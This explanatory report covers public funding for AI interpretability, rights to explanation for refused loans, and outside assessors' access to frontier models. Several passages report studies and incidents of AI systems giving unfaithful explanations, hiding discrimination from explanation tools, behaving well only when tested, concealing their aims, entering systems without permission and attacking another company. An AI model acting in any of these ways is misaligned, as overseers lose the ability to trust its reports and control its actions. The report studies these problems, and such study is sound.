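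DARPA expected teams to follow one of three strategies. They could modify a neural network so that it learned more explainable features or produced an explanation along with its answer. They could replace the network with a model that people can read directly, such as a list of if-then rules. Or they could treat the network as a black box, vary its inputs, and fit a simpler model to the results. DARPA assumed the most accurate methods tended to be the hardest to explain, and it wanted to give future engineers a range of compromises between accuracy and explainability.

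Some teams did look inside networks. Charles River Analytics searched a network's internal representations for user-defined concepts, then added or removed those concepts in experiments to see what changed. It used the results to build a causal model, which it turned into a story for the user. Other researchers in the programme worked on network dissection, which matches individual neurons to visual concepts. David Bau, who had helped develop that method, later wrote the best-known academic defence of curiosity. DARPA therefore funded some precursors of today's mechanistic research, although the programme's purpose was not to understand networks.

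### Testing explanations on people

DARPA used the term "appropriate trust" to mean that a user relies on an AI system when it is right and doubts it when it is wrong. Suppose a system recommends 100 videos to an analyst and 80 of them deserve her attention. If she accepts every recommendation, she makes 80 correct decisions. A useful explanation might help her reject 10 of the 20 bad recommendations while wrongly rejecting 4 good ones, which would raise the total to 86. A vivid explanation might only make her more confident, without changing any of her decisions.

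Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for measuring the effect of explanations on users. One group used the explainable system without explanations. A second saw an explanation for every decision, and a third saw explanations with parts missing, so that researchers could tell which parts mattered. The fourth used the best available system that couldn't produce explanations.

The last comparison is the most demanding. The analyst would do better accepting every recommendation from a system that can't explain itself but is right 90 times out of 100 than using the explainable one. A team that only compared its own system with and without explanations would miss this. The control group served the same purpose as the strong baselines that the Google DeepMind team later wanted for sparse autoencoders.

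Besides measuring the final decision, researchers asked users whether an explanation was clear and useful. They also tested whether users could predict what the system would do next and whether they knew its strengths and weaknesses. Correcting the system's mistakes counted as extra credit because DARPA thought most techniques of the time could not support it.

About 12,700 people took part in these studies over the whole programme. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, while the other 10,800 (85%) worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. This gave the teams large samples quickly, but presumably few participants were intelligence analysts or military operators. An explanation that helps an online worker identify a bird may not help a specialist who already knows what to look for.

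### What the programme's managers concluded

When the XAI programme ended in 2021, its managers and chief evaluator concluded that no single kind of explanation would suit everyone. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and AI systems were still far from adjusting their explanations in this way. The managers and evaluator considered careful user studies the best available way to test explanations, and found that the strongest teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in how people use computers.

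They also revised the assumption that explainability reduces accuracy. Some systems performed better when researchers trained them to produce explanations, perhaps because the explanations gave them extra information to learn from. One result from the University of California, Berkeley suggested that letting users give a system advice increased their trust in it, beyond any benefit from its explanations.

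DARPA had planned to give all teams the same test problems, but its evaluators decided they would learn more from a variety of tasks. They instead developed a system for scoring the quality of each team's user study. The change gave researchers more freedom but made it harder to tell which method worked best.

The other change affected the programme's most theoretical task. The psychology team was supposed to deliver a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. The call set a date for it, and in March 2019 DARPA was still telling Congress that it would refine the model and improve its predictions. The team never completed the computational model and instead produced descriptive models, which helped others design their studies.

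### Why little of it addressed language models

DARPA wrote its call for proposals in 2016, a year before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The programme's test problems therefore reflected the AI of the time, which mostly labelled images or chose the next move in a simulation. Users can question the decisions of such systems one at a time. For example, if a system labels an image as a truck, a map that highlights the wheels at least partly explains why.

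The same approach is much less useful for an AI agent that works for hours and then enters a computer system without permission. Highlighting the words that mattered most to its last action would leave out the plan that led to it. Replacing the agent with a readable list of rules would lose most of its abilities. Black-box approximation with a simple model still works on small decisions, but is unlikely to reproduce the agent's whole behaviour.

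XAI's researchers worried that users would trust a useful machine too much or too little, whereas many safety researchers now worry about a model that conceals its aims. Such a model could give explanations that users find clear and helpful, and it would score well in a user study unless its deception worsened results on the task being measured. In 2021 the programme's managers thought fears of an AI catastrophe had receded since 2015.

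The experimental methods have remained more useful than the explanation techniques. Anyone who sells a tool for interpreting a model's internal reasoning could still use them to test whether people make better decisions with the tool than without it.

### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

Interpretability became a national priority again in July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. DARPA would lead it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university science, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the plan recommended this because unpredictable AI is hard to use in national security, where mistakes can have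 very serious consequences.

The result is AI Forge, whose organisers brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies in January 2026 to agree on research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams published in June, lists fifteen problems. Five are on interpretability, under the heading "Enabling Actionable Understanding", which echoes the academic movement for actionable interpretability.

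The first of the five could suit an ambitious researcher. DARPA wants to know which of a model's internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress, so that operators can predict what the model will do. DARPA also mentions using these methods to extract new ideas from scientific models, as Goodfire does. But the guide describes the work as moving from academic demonstrations to robust tools, which suggests DARPA thinks much of the basic science is already in place. Sharkey and colleagues' review of the field's open problems gives reasons to doubt this.

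Two others are pragmatic. In one, researchers must work without access to the model's internals to trace failures that appear only after a long series of interactions. The other covers agents' plans, tools and memory. A successful team would help an operator find out why an agent took a series of actions. Anthropic's interpretability team has had to do similar work for its own incidents.

The fourth problem is the closest to XAI. DARPA wants automatic explanations suited to different users, but it warns that automation can produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much. The warning is justified, because natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details. The fifth problem, how to judge AI-generated science when the AI knows more than the experts, has little to do with interpretability in the usual sense.

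The programme's manager offers universities from $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026). Teams that pass a first review present their ideas at a "Pitch Day". On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. By August, more than a year after the Action Plan, the programme's research questions were set and the first round of applications had closed. Its online portal, run by GovSignals, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

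DARPA is also trying a different approach, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning, where each conclusion follows from earlier ones by explicit rules. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes a 2026 call worth up to $2 million per project, with a first phase of 15 months. The combination could give stronger guarantees than a probe. Like OpenAI's sparse models, though, it requires building a different kind of system and doesn't explain the ones people already use.

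### Science agencies and safety institutes

NSF's best-known contribution to interpretability is a piece of research infrastructure, the National Deep Inference Fabric, to which it awarded $9 million in 2024. The project, led by Bau at Northeastern University, lets researchers run experiments inside large open-weight models they couldn't host themselves. They can use it for ambitious work, such as tracing circuits, or pragmatic work, such as training probes. NSF can also check on schedule whether the service works, without requiring anyone to promise a discovery by a certain date.

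Britain's AI Security Institute funds outside research as well as testing frontier models. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from public and private backers, offering grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and supported about 60 projects in eight countries. Interpretability is one of about a dozen subjects it covers. Others, such as computational complexity and game theory, are theoretical, so a mathematician with no tool to demonstrate has a better chance of funding here than at AI Forge.

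One of the project's partners is the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Canada set up in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. More than half of that pays for research run by CIFAR, a research organisation that also coordinates Canada's national AI strategy. CIFAR's programme covers AI safety broadly and isn't devoted to either interpretability goal.

None of these agencies uses the terms in the last column below, which classifies each programme by what a successful team would produce.

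| Programme | Money | What researchers are paid to produce | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI, US, 2017–2021 | $17.4 million in 2018, rising to $26.1 million requested for 2020 | Explanations that improve an analyst's or operator's decisions | User-facing explanation |
| AI Forge (interpretability), US, 2026 | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | Ways to predict, trace and audit failures | Mainly pragmatic, partly user-facing |
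| CLARA, US, 2026 | Up to $2 million per project | New systems with reasoning that people can check | Ambitious, but only for new systems |
| National Deep Inference Fabric, US, from 2024 | $9 million | A shared service for experiments on large models | Supports both |
| Alignment Project, UK, from 2025 | £27 million by February 2026 | Theory and experiments on controlling advanced AI | Mixed |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, from 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Research on a wide range of AI risks | Mixed |

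The differences largely reflect whom each agency serves. A defence agency has operators who need to decide whether to use a system, so it pays for tools and tests them on tasks like the ones those operators do. A science agency serves researchers and can limit itself to giving them better equipment. A safety institute has to judge models more capable than today's, which gives it a reason to support theory as well as tests. AI Forge combines all three kinds of agency, but most of its interpretability problems are written for operators.

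### Whether governments will fund slow research

The usual argument for public funding is that companies neglect unprofitable research. DARPA makes this argument for AI Forge, and NSF gives the same reason, saying that the problems lack immediate commercial applications and are not the main focus of private industry. The argument seems stronger now that the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind give less weight to the long effort to understand models fully.

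AI Forge is a poor example of it, however. Its projects last at most a year, a similar timescale to the 6 to 18 months in which Anthropic's team hopes its own work will become useful. DARPA also plans to revise the list of problems every six months. A team that wanted five years to reverse-engineer a model would need several consecutive awards, and DARPA might drop its problem from the list after the first. The eight companies helped to agree on that list, and the programme depends on them for models and computing power. They may know better than anyone which problems are urgent, but they are less likely to notice the problems they neglect.

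XAI teams had four years, much longer than most of the grants and company plans described so far. The programme produced useful experience with user studies and some early work on what individual neurons represent. But its theory of explanation fell short, and the circuits research that gave mechanistic interpretability its name developed mainly inside AI companies.

XAI also shows the main risk of planning far ahead. By the time the last teams reported, other kinds of AI had become more important than the ones they had set out to explain. DARPA's six-month revisions are a reasonable response, although they make slow research harder. NSF's approach avoids some of this conflict because researchers can use the same infrastructure to study new models as they appear, as long as someone keeps paying to run it. They also don't have to predict in the first year what they will find.

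Long projects also need stable political goals. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The British institute later funded a broad programme of alignment research, so a change of name doesn't necessarily change the research. But a researcher who starts a ten-year project with public money will probably have to explain its purpose to several successive governments, some of which will want it for different reasons.

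## Legal demands for explanation

A government can create demand for explanations without paying for any research. If a law requires banks to give reasons for refusing a loan, every bank that uses AI to make those decisions needs a way to produce the reasons. Banks spend compliance money on buying or building tools for this, and researchers find work making the tools faster and more reliable. Most of this work explains single decisions, so it belongs with the user-facing explanations that DARPA wanted rather than with either of the field's two main goals.

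### European rights to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as automatically refusing them credit. The person can generally ask for human intervention and contest the decision. They also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", though lawyers disputed for years what that phrase meant.

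The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. It told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought it should also disclose its formula and the value it had assigned her for each factor.

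The Court of Justice decided that she had "a genuine right to an explanation". However complex the calculation, the firm had to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because a customer couldn't easily understand them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

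The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" uses, including credit assessment. Its *Article 13* requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the businesses using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any technical features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so developers can choose their methods.

The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when a person was involved in the decision. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which is one reason its practical effect is likely to be limited, according to an essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research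 programme. BEUC, a consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, wants explanations that help people challenge decisions (*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

### American reasons for refusing credit

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used modern AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* generally gives a lender 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

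The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly. The commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

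The agency had also issued guidance specifically about AI, but the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that in May 2025 it withdrew a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms. Another withdrawn circular addressed whether lenders using AI could tick reasons on a sample form when those weren't the real ones (CFPB, 2024). The underlying rule still requires accurate reasons.

In 2026 the agency changed other parts of the same regulation and removed the "effects test", as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. The test had let regulators treat a seemingly neutral lending policy as discriminatory because of its results. Lenders now have less legal reason to search their models for hidden discrimination, although the problem remains. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a November warning from the Federal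 Reserve that rent and employment records can stand in for characteristics lenders may not use.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). A bank could meet much of this duty with good records and a customer website, without learning anything new about its model.

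### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores applicants on four factors and requires a total of 120 points. It rejects an applicant who scores 90. Under the American commentary, the bank can give as its reasons the factors on which she scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
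|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 38 | 8 | 42 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 28 | 3 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 121 | 31 | 150 | 60 |

Her main problem is debt, followed by missed payments, when she is compared with applicants who barely passed, but it is her short credit history, followed by debt, when she is compared with all applicants. If the bank lists two reasons, the letter she receives will depend on the comparison, though nothing about her or the model has changed. The first letter might lead her to pay off a loan, and the second to wait a few years.

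The European court's suggestion would give her more practical information. Suppose repayments take up 45% of her income, and each percentage point less would add two points to her score. The bank could tell her that she would have passed if repayments had taken up 30%, with everything else the same. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision.

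Many AI models don't add up points so simply, so a bank may need a post hoc method, which produces an explanation after the model has decided. One of the best known, SHAP, uses an idea from game theory called the Shapley value. It starts from a typical applicant, switches each factor to this applicant's value one at a time, and records how the score changes. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of switching:

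φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of factors, S is a set of factors already switched, v is the resulting score, and the sum covers every set that leaves out factor i. Suppose heavy debt alone would lower the applicant's score by 10 points, a short history alone would lower it by 10, and the two together would lower it by 50. Whichever factor is switched first lowers the score by 10 and the other lowers it by 40, so each factor's average is 25 points.

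The bank could use these values to rank its reasons. But paying off the debt would raise the applicant's score by 40 points, not 25, because she would then lose only 10 points for her short history. A method that produces suitable reasons for an American letter can therefore give a poor answer to the European question of what would have changed the result.

If the bank refuses 100,000 people a year and an employee needs ten minutes to work out the reasons for each refusal, that adds up to about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time jobs. Software would be much cheaper. But with 30 factors, an exact Shapley calculation could involve more than a billion combinations, so researchers have a reason to look for shortcuts. The legal duty has therefore produced a research topic that doesn't require anyone to find out how a neural network represents debt.

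appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, makes the same connection by matching explainability techniques to individual paragraphs of Article 13. Madsen and colleagues report that industry mainly uses post hoc methods, even for assessing loans. Such companies usually lack the expertise to build their own interpretable models, and simple readable ones such as decision trees often perform worse.

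### Why a circuit would not satisfy the law

Suppose instead that a language model refused the loan, and researchers found a circuit that compared the applicant's debt with her income and triggered the refusal. An American lender would only have to give "debt relative to income" as the reason. In Europe, a diagram of the circuit would resemble the step-by-step description that the Court of Justice considered insufficient, and the applicant would still want to know how much less debt would have been acceptable.

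The circuit might also be in a model that didn't make the decision. If a separate scoring system makes the decision and a language model only writes the letter, a circuit in the language model could explain the letter's wording but not the refusal. A bank that rents its language model over the internet usually can't examine the model's internals.

It would be easier to ask the language model for its reasons. The answer would probably be concise and intelligible, as the Court of Justice requires, but it might not describe the principles actually applied.

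### Plausible explanations that are wrong

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Madsen and colleagues warn that a false but convincing explanation can give people unjustified confidence in AI. Post hoc methods can also contradict one another. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

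A dishonest lender could exploit the way these methods work. LIME, another popular post hoc method, makes many altered copies of an application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results. Many of the copies don't look like real applications. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that could spot the copies. The models discriminated against real people but used a harmless factor on the copies, so the explanations could hide the discrimination. In a test on data from 1,000 German loan applicants, the hidden factor was gender. The trick worked better on LIME than on SHAP. The research showed that such deception is possible, but not that lenders do it.

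Language models' explanations of their own answers can also mislead people. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged two models toward wrong answers, for instance by giving them example questions whose correct answer was always "A". Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the nudge. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet still acknowledged using a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one.

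*Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) says that a model's explanations in ordinary language are especially likely to be made up when it writes them after answering. A bank that copied such an explanation into a refusal letter could break the American rule, even if the letter sounded reasonable.

A bank can check a counterfactual explanation more easily than a ranking of reasons. It can lower the debt on the application, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. The bank doesn't need to examine the model's internals for this, so even a legal duty to give accurate reasons often creates demand only for better black-box tests.

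### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The EU was due to apply most of its high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them, mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The uses covered by the December 2027 date include credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

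The delay covers Article 13, but its effect on Article 86 is unclear. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that lawmakers left Article 86 off the list of postponed provisions. But they did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is uncertain whether someone refused a loan could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

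According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the high-risk duties will generally apply to a system already in use by the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank therefore has a reason to install a system early and avoid major design changes, which would reduce demand for new explanation tools even after that date.

The delay could leave companies that sell such tools short of money. A startup that raised enough in February 2026 to last two years might have expected many European customers by August. It would now have only about two months of money left when the duties begin. Cooley advises businesses to keep preparing, but the standards are unfinished, and a bank could reasonably worry that a tool it bought now would fail to meet them.

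The GDPR still requires banks to explain automated refusals, so demand for explanations won't disappear in the meantime. That law may change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that lawmakers were still negotiating amendments to the GDPR after the changes to the AI Act took effect.

### Rules for the most capable models

The main laws on frontier models don't require evidence from inside a model, even though they address catastrophes rather than individual refusals. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign its safety chapter to evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art". Its examples include question sets, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps people do dangerous things, all of which a company can carry out without examining the model's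 activations.

The code mentions transparency into a model's written reasoning as an emerging safety measure. That recommendation is now less useful because the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar. A company could include interpretability evidence in its published reports, but neither law requires it.

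Under the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model and request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which other software uses a model. The wording seems broad enough to include access to activations, although the Act doesn't mention them. This power mainly creates a need for a few skilled investigators, rather than the market that a duty on every developer would create.

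The words "state-of-the-art" could eventually matter more. Auditors have already learned from steering that a perfect score on a behavioural test can be misleading. If such white-box checks become normal practice at the leading labs, regulators could argue that a company that omits them no longer meets the code's standard. This would avoid Amodei's objection that requiring companies to scan their models would force lawmakers to choose a method in advance.

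### Shallow explanations and steady demand

Most of these laws encourage shallow explanations. An American lender that completely understood its network would send much the same letter as one that had only ranked four factors correctly. Researchers who want to sell to compliance departments therefore have more reason to work on fast, stable rankings of the factors in customer data than on features or circuits.

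A bank's spending on compliance doesn't necessarily take money from ambitious interpretability research, because its compliance department would not have funded research on circuits anyway. It would do so only if the same researchers or funders moved to compliance work. The partners that Goodfire names are in technology, medicine and biology, not lending, and there is little sign of such a move among the main mechanistic groups. The market for legally required explanations seems to have grown mostly alongside these groups.

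Shallow explanations can also be useful. Madsen and colleagues describe an automated hiring system that rejected applicants for a clerk's job because they hadn't mentioned buffing floors. No standard fairness test would check for this, but a simple list of the words that affected the system's decisions might reveal it.

The best argument for legal demand is that it is steady. Banks refuse loans every year, whether or not investors or foundations are interested in interpretability. AI companies also create steady demand because they need to monitor their models. Newer legal rules, however, have been much less dependable than older ones. Europe moved its deadline at the last moment, and the American agency withdrew its guidance on AI within three years, while the basic duty to give reasons for refusing credit survived.

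That older duty could create some demand for deeper methods when an applicant disputes the reasons she received, though courts will need experts for such disputes far less often than banks need letters giving reasons. The Austrian customer had good reason to doubt the firm's explanation, because it contradicted the firm's actual assessment. For an ordinary scoring model, an expert could usually settle the dispute by running the model again with different data. If a language model had made the decision, the expert might also need to look inside it, because the model's explanation of its decision could be false and the model might behave differently when examined.

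## Access to models and compute, and who should do which work

To look inside a language model, interpretability researchers need either a copy of it or permission from the company that runs it, as well as computers large enough to hold it. Some studies cost less than a textbook, while others are impossible for anyone outside the company that built the model, so access partly determines which institutions can pursue which goals.

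### What each kind of study needs

The cheapest studies use only a model's written output. A student who collects 10,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each from a commercial model that costs $15 per million tokens would pay $150. A model's raw written reasoning can be harder to get. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) lists it among the types of privileged access the nonprofit had to negotiate.

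To record activations, the student needs a model she can run herself. Each parameter usually takes up two bytes, so a model with 32 billion parameters, like the Qwen model that Cammarata studied, needs 64 gigabytes of memory. It fits on one 80-gigabyte data-centre processor, which she might rent for $3 an hour.

If she then trains a probe, nearly all the computing cost comes from running the model on her examples. FAR.AI's group used 163,016 transcripts for its lie detectors. If they averaged 2,000 tokens, and the model does two operations per parameter for each token, the total would be:

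163,016 × 2,000 × 2 × 32 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 14.5 hours, for less than $50. Assembling and checking the transcripts would cost far more in salaries.

A full set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is much more expensive than the probe. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's free collection, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 (about 3.1 × 10²³ operations). A fifth of GPT-3's total would take about 43,000 hours on the same rented processor and cost about $130,000, or 3,000 times as much as the probe. That estimate leaves out failed experiments and storage. Saving 4,000 two-byte numbers per token from a single layer takes 32 terabytes for 4 billion tokens, and a full set covers every layer. A university group with one of Schmidt Sciences' pilot grants could pay for the computing, but doing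 so would use between an eighth and almost half of the grant.

Studying a frontier model during training requires checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive stages) and records of what the developer did at each stage, and nobody can rent either. Even developers try to limit spending when they work with models this large. Cost was one reason Google DeepMind's team read Gemini's reasoning before trying any white-box method.

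| Kind of study | What researchers need | Illustrative computing cost | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outputs | An account with the company | $150 for 10,000 replies | Almost anyone |
| Running an open-weight model | One large processor | $3 an hour | Most university groups |
| Training a probe | The same, plus labelled examples | Under $50 | Most university groups |
| Training a full set of SAEs | Thousands of processor-days and a lot of storage | $130,000 or more | Labs, well-funded startups and nonprofits, a few universities |
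| Studying a frontier model during training | Checkpoints, training records and permission | No market price | The developer and anyone it lets in |

### Free tools and shared computers

Outsiders can avoid the cost of training SAEs by downloading someone else's, such as Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind has already paid for. If 100 groups use a set that cost $130,000 to train, the cost comes to $1,300 per group. But Gemma Scope's users can only study the Gemma 2 models, and they can't find out how training the SAEs differently would have changed the results. If Goodfire is right that researchers can study neurons directly, the cost of training SAEs will matter much less.

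Anyone can download a very large open-weight model, but few groups can run one. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes, so it needs at least 11 of the student's processors. Renting them year-round would cost about $290,000. A group that runs experiments for five hours a week would use them only 3% of the time, so about 30 such groups could share them.

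The National Deep Inference Fabric, which David Bau's team runs with US government money, lets many people use one copy of a model. A researcher writes an experiment in Python and sends it to the service, which applies it while the model is running and returns the results.

An AI company could offer the same service for a closed model, because users never receive the parameters. However, rivals could still learn a good deal about how the model works from the activations. Outsiders who want to study closed frontier models in depth have so far had to work under an agreement with the developer, sometimes in its offices.

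### From testing finished models to working inside the company

OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says that the company has let outsiders test early checkpoints before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these testers examined behaviors and capabilities such as scheming, deception and offensive hacking. Several AI companies gave outsiders more access in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and a wide range of private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could include in the public report.

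Outside evaluators still wanted to see more of how companies develop their models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) discusses the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier. A misaligned model might do serious damage while a company is using it internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them.

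Anthropic's researchers had to change Claude's activations to find out how much its test scores meant, which is an argument for access to activations. Apollo Research and researchers from MIT, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, in a paper summarised in Apollo's *All Science Papers*. Black-box tools have sometimes beaten white-box ones, but an auditor who can use both can find out which works better on the model being audited.

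### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors that month, including a principle that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors published their findings.

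On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, with the assessors' own.

| Assessor | Subject | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
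| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and aligning models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's platform | Findings as the work progresses, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | A report on released models only, after redactions |

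Of the four assignments, only Goodfire's centres on model internals, so working inside a company doesn't necessarily mean doing interpretability research. Goodfire's assignment is also the most practical. Transluce may use some of its own tools, but its main task is to judge OpenAI's tests. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI agreed to open.

Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks. Apollo's team of six has four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which amounts to about two years of work for one person. That may be enough to judge whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people, but the agreements are too short for a sustained attempt to find out how the model computes. So far, outsiders have worked inside companies to answer defined safety questions, which favours pragmatic work.

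### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

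Transluce controls the text of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because some of the worst risks may arise in those models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone other than the company's managers will see them. Transluce can also ask for more access during the pilot, and it has promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

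These rights to describe the limits are valuable because a reader who knows that OpenAI withheld a model's training data can give the conclusion less weight. But the reader still can't check what the data would have shown.

### The complaint about employee-level access

Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow assignments and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees from raising concerns about the company.

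Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

The criticism is fair when measured against what Altman promised, and Apollo's own account supports it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge, but he is glad that it chose credible partners when it did not have to choose any.

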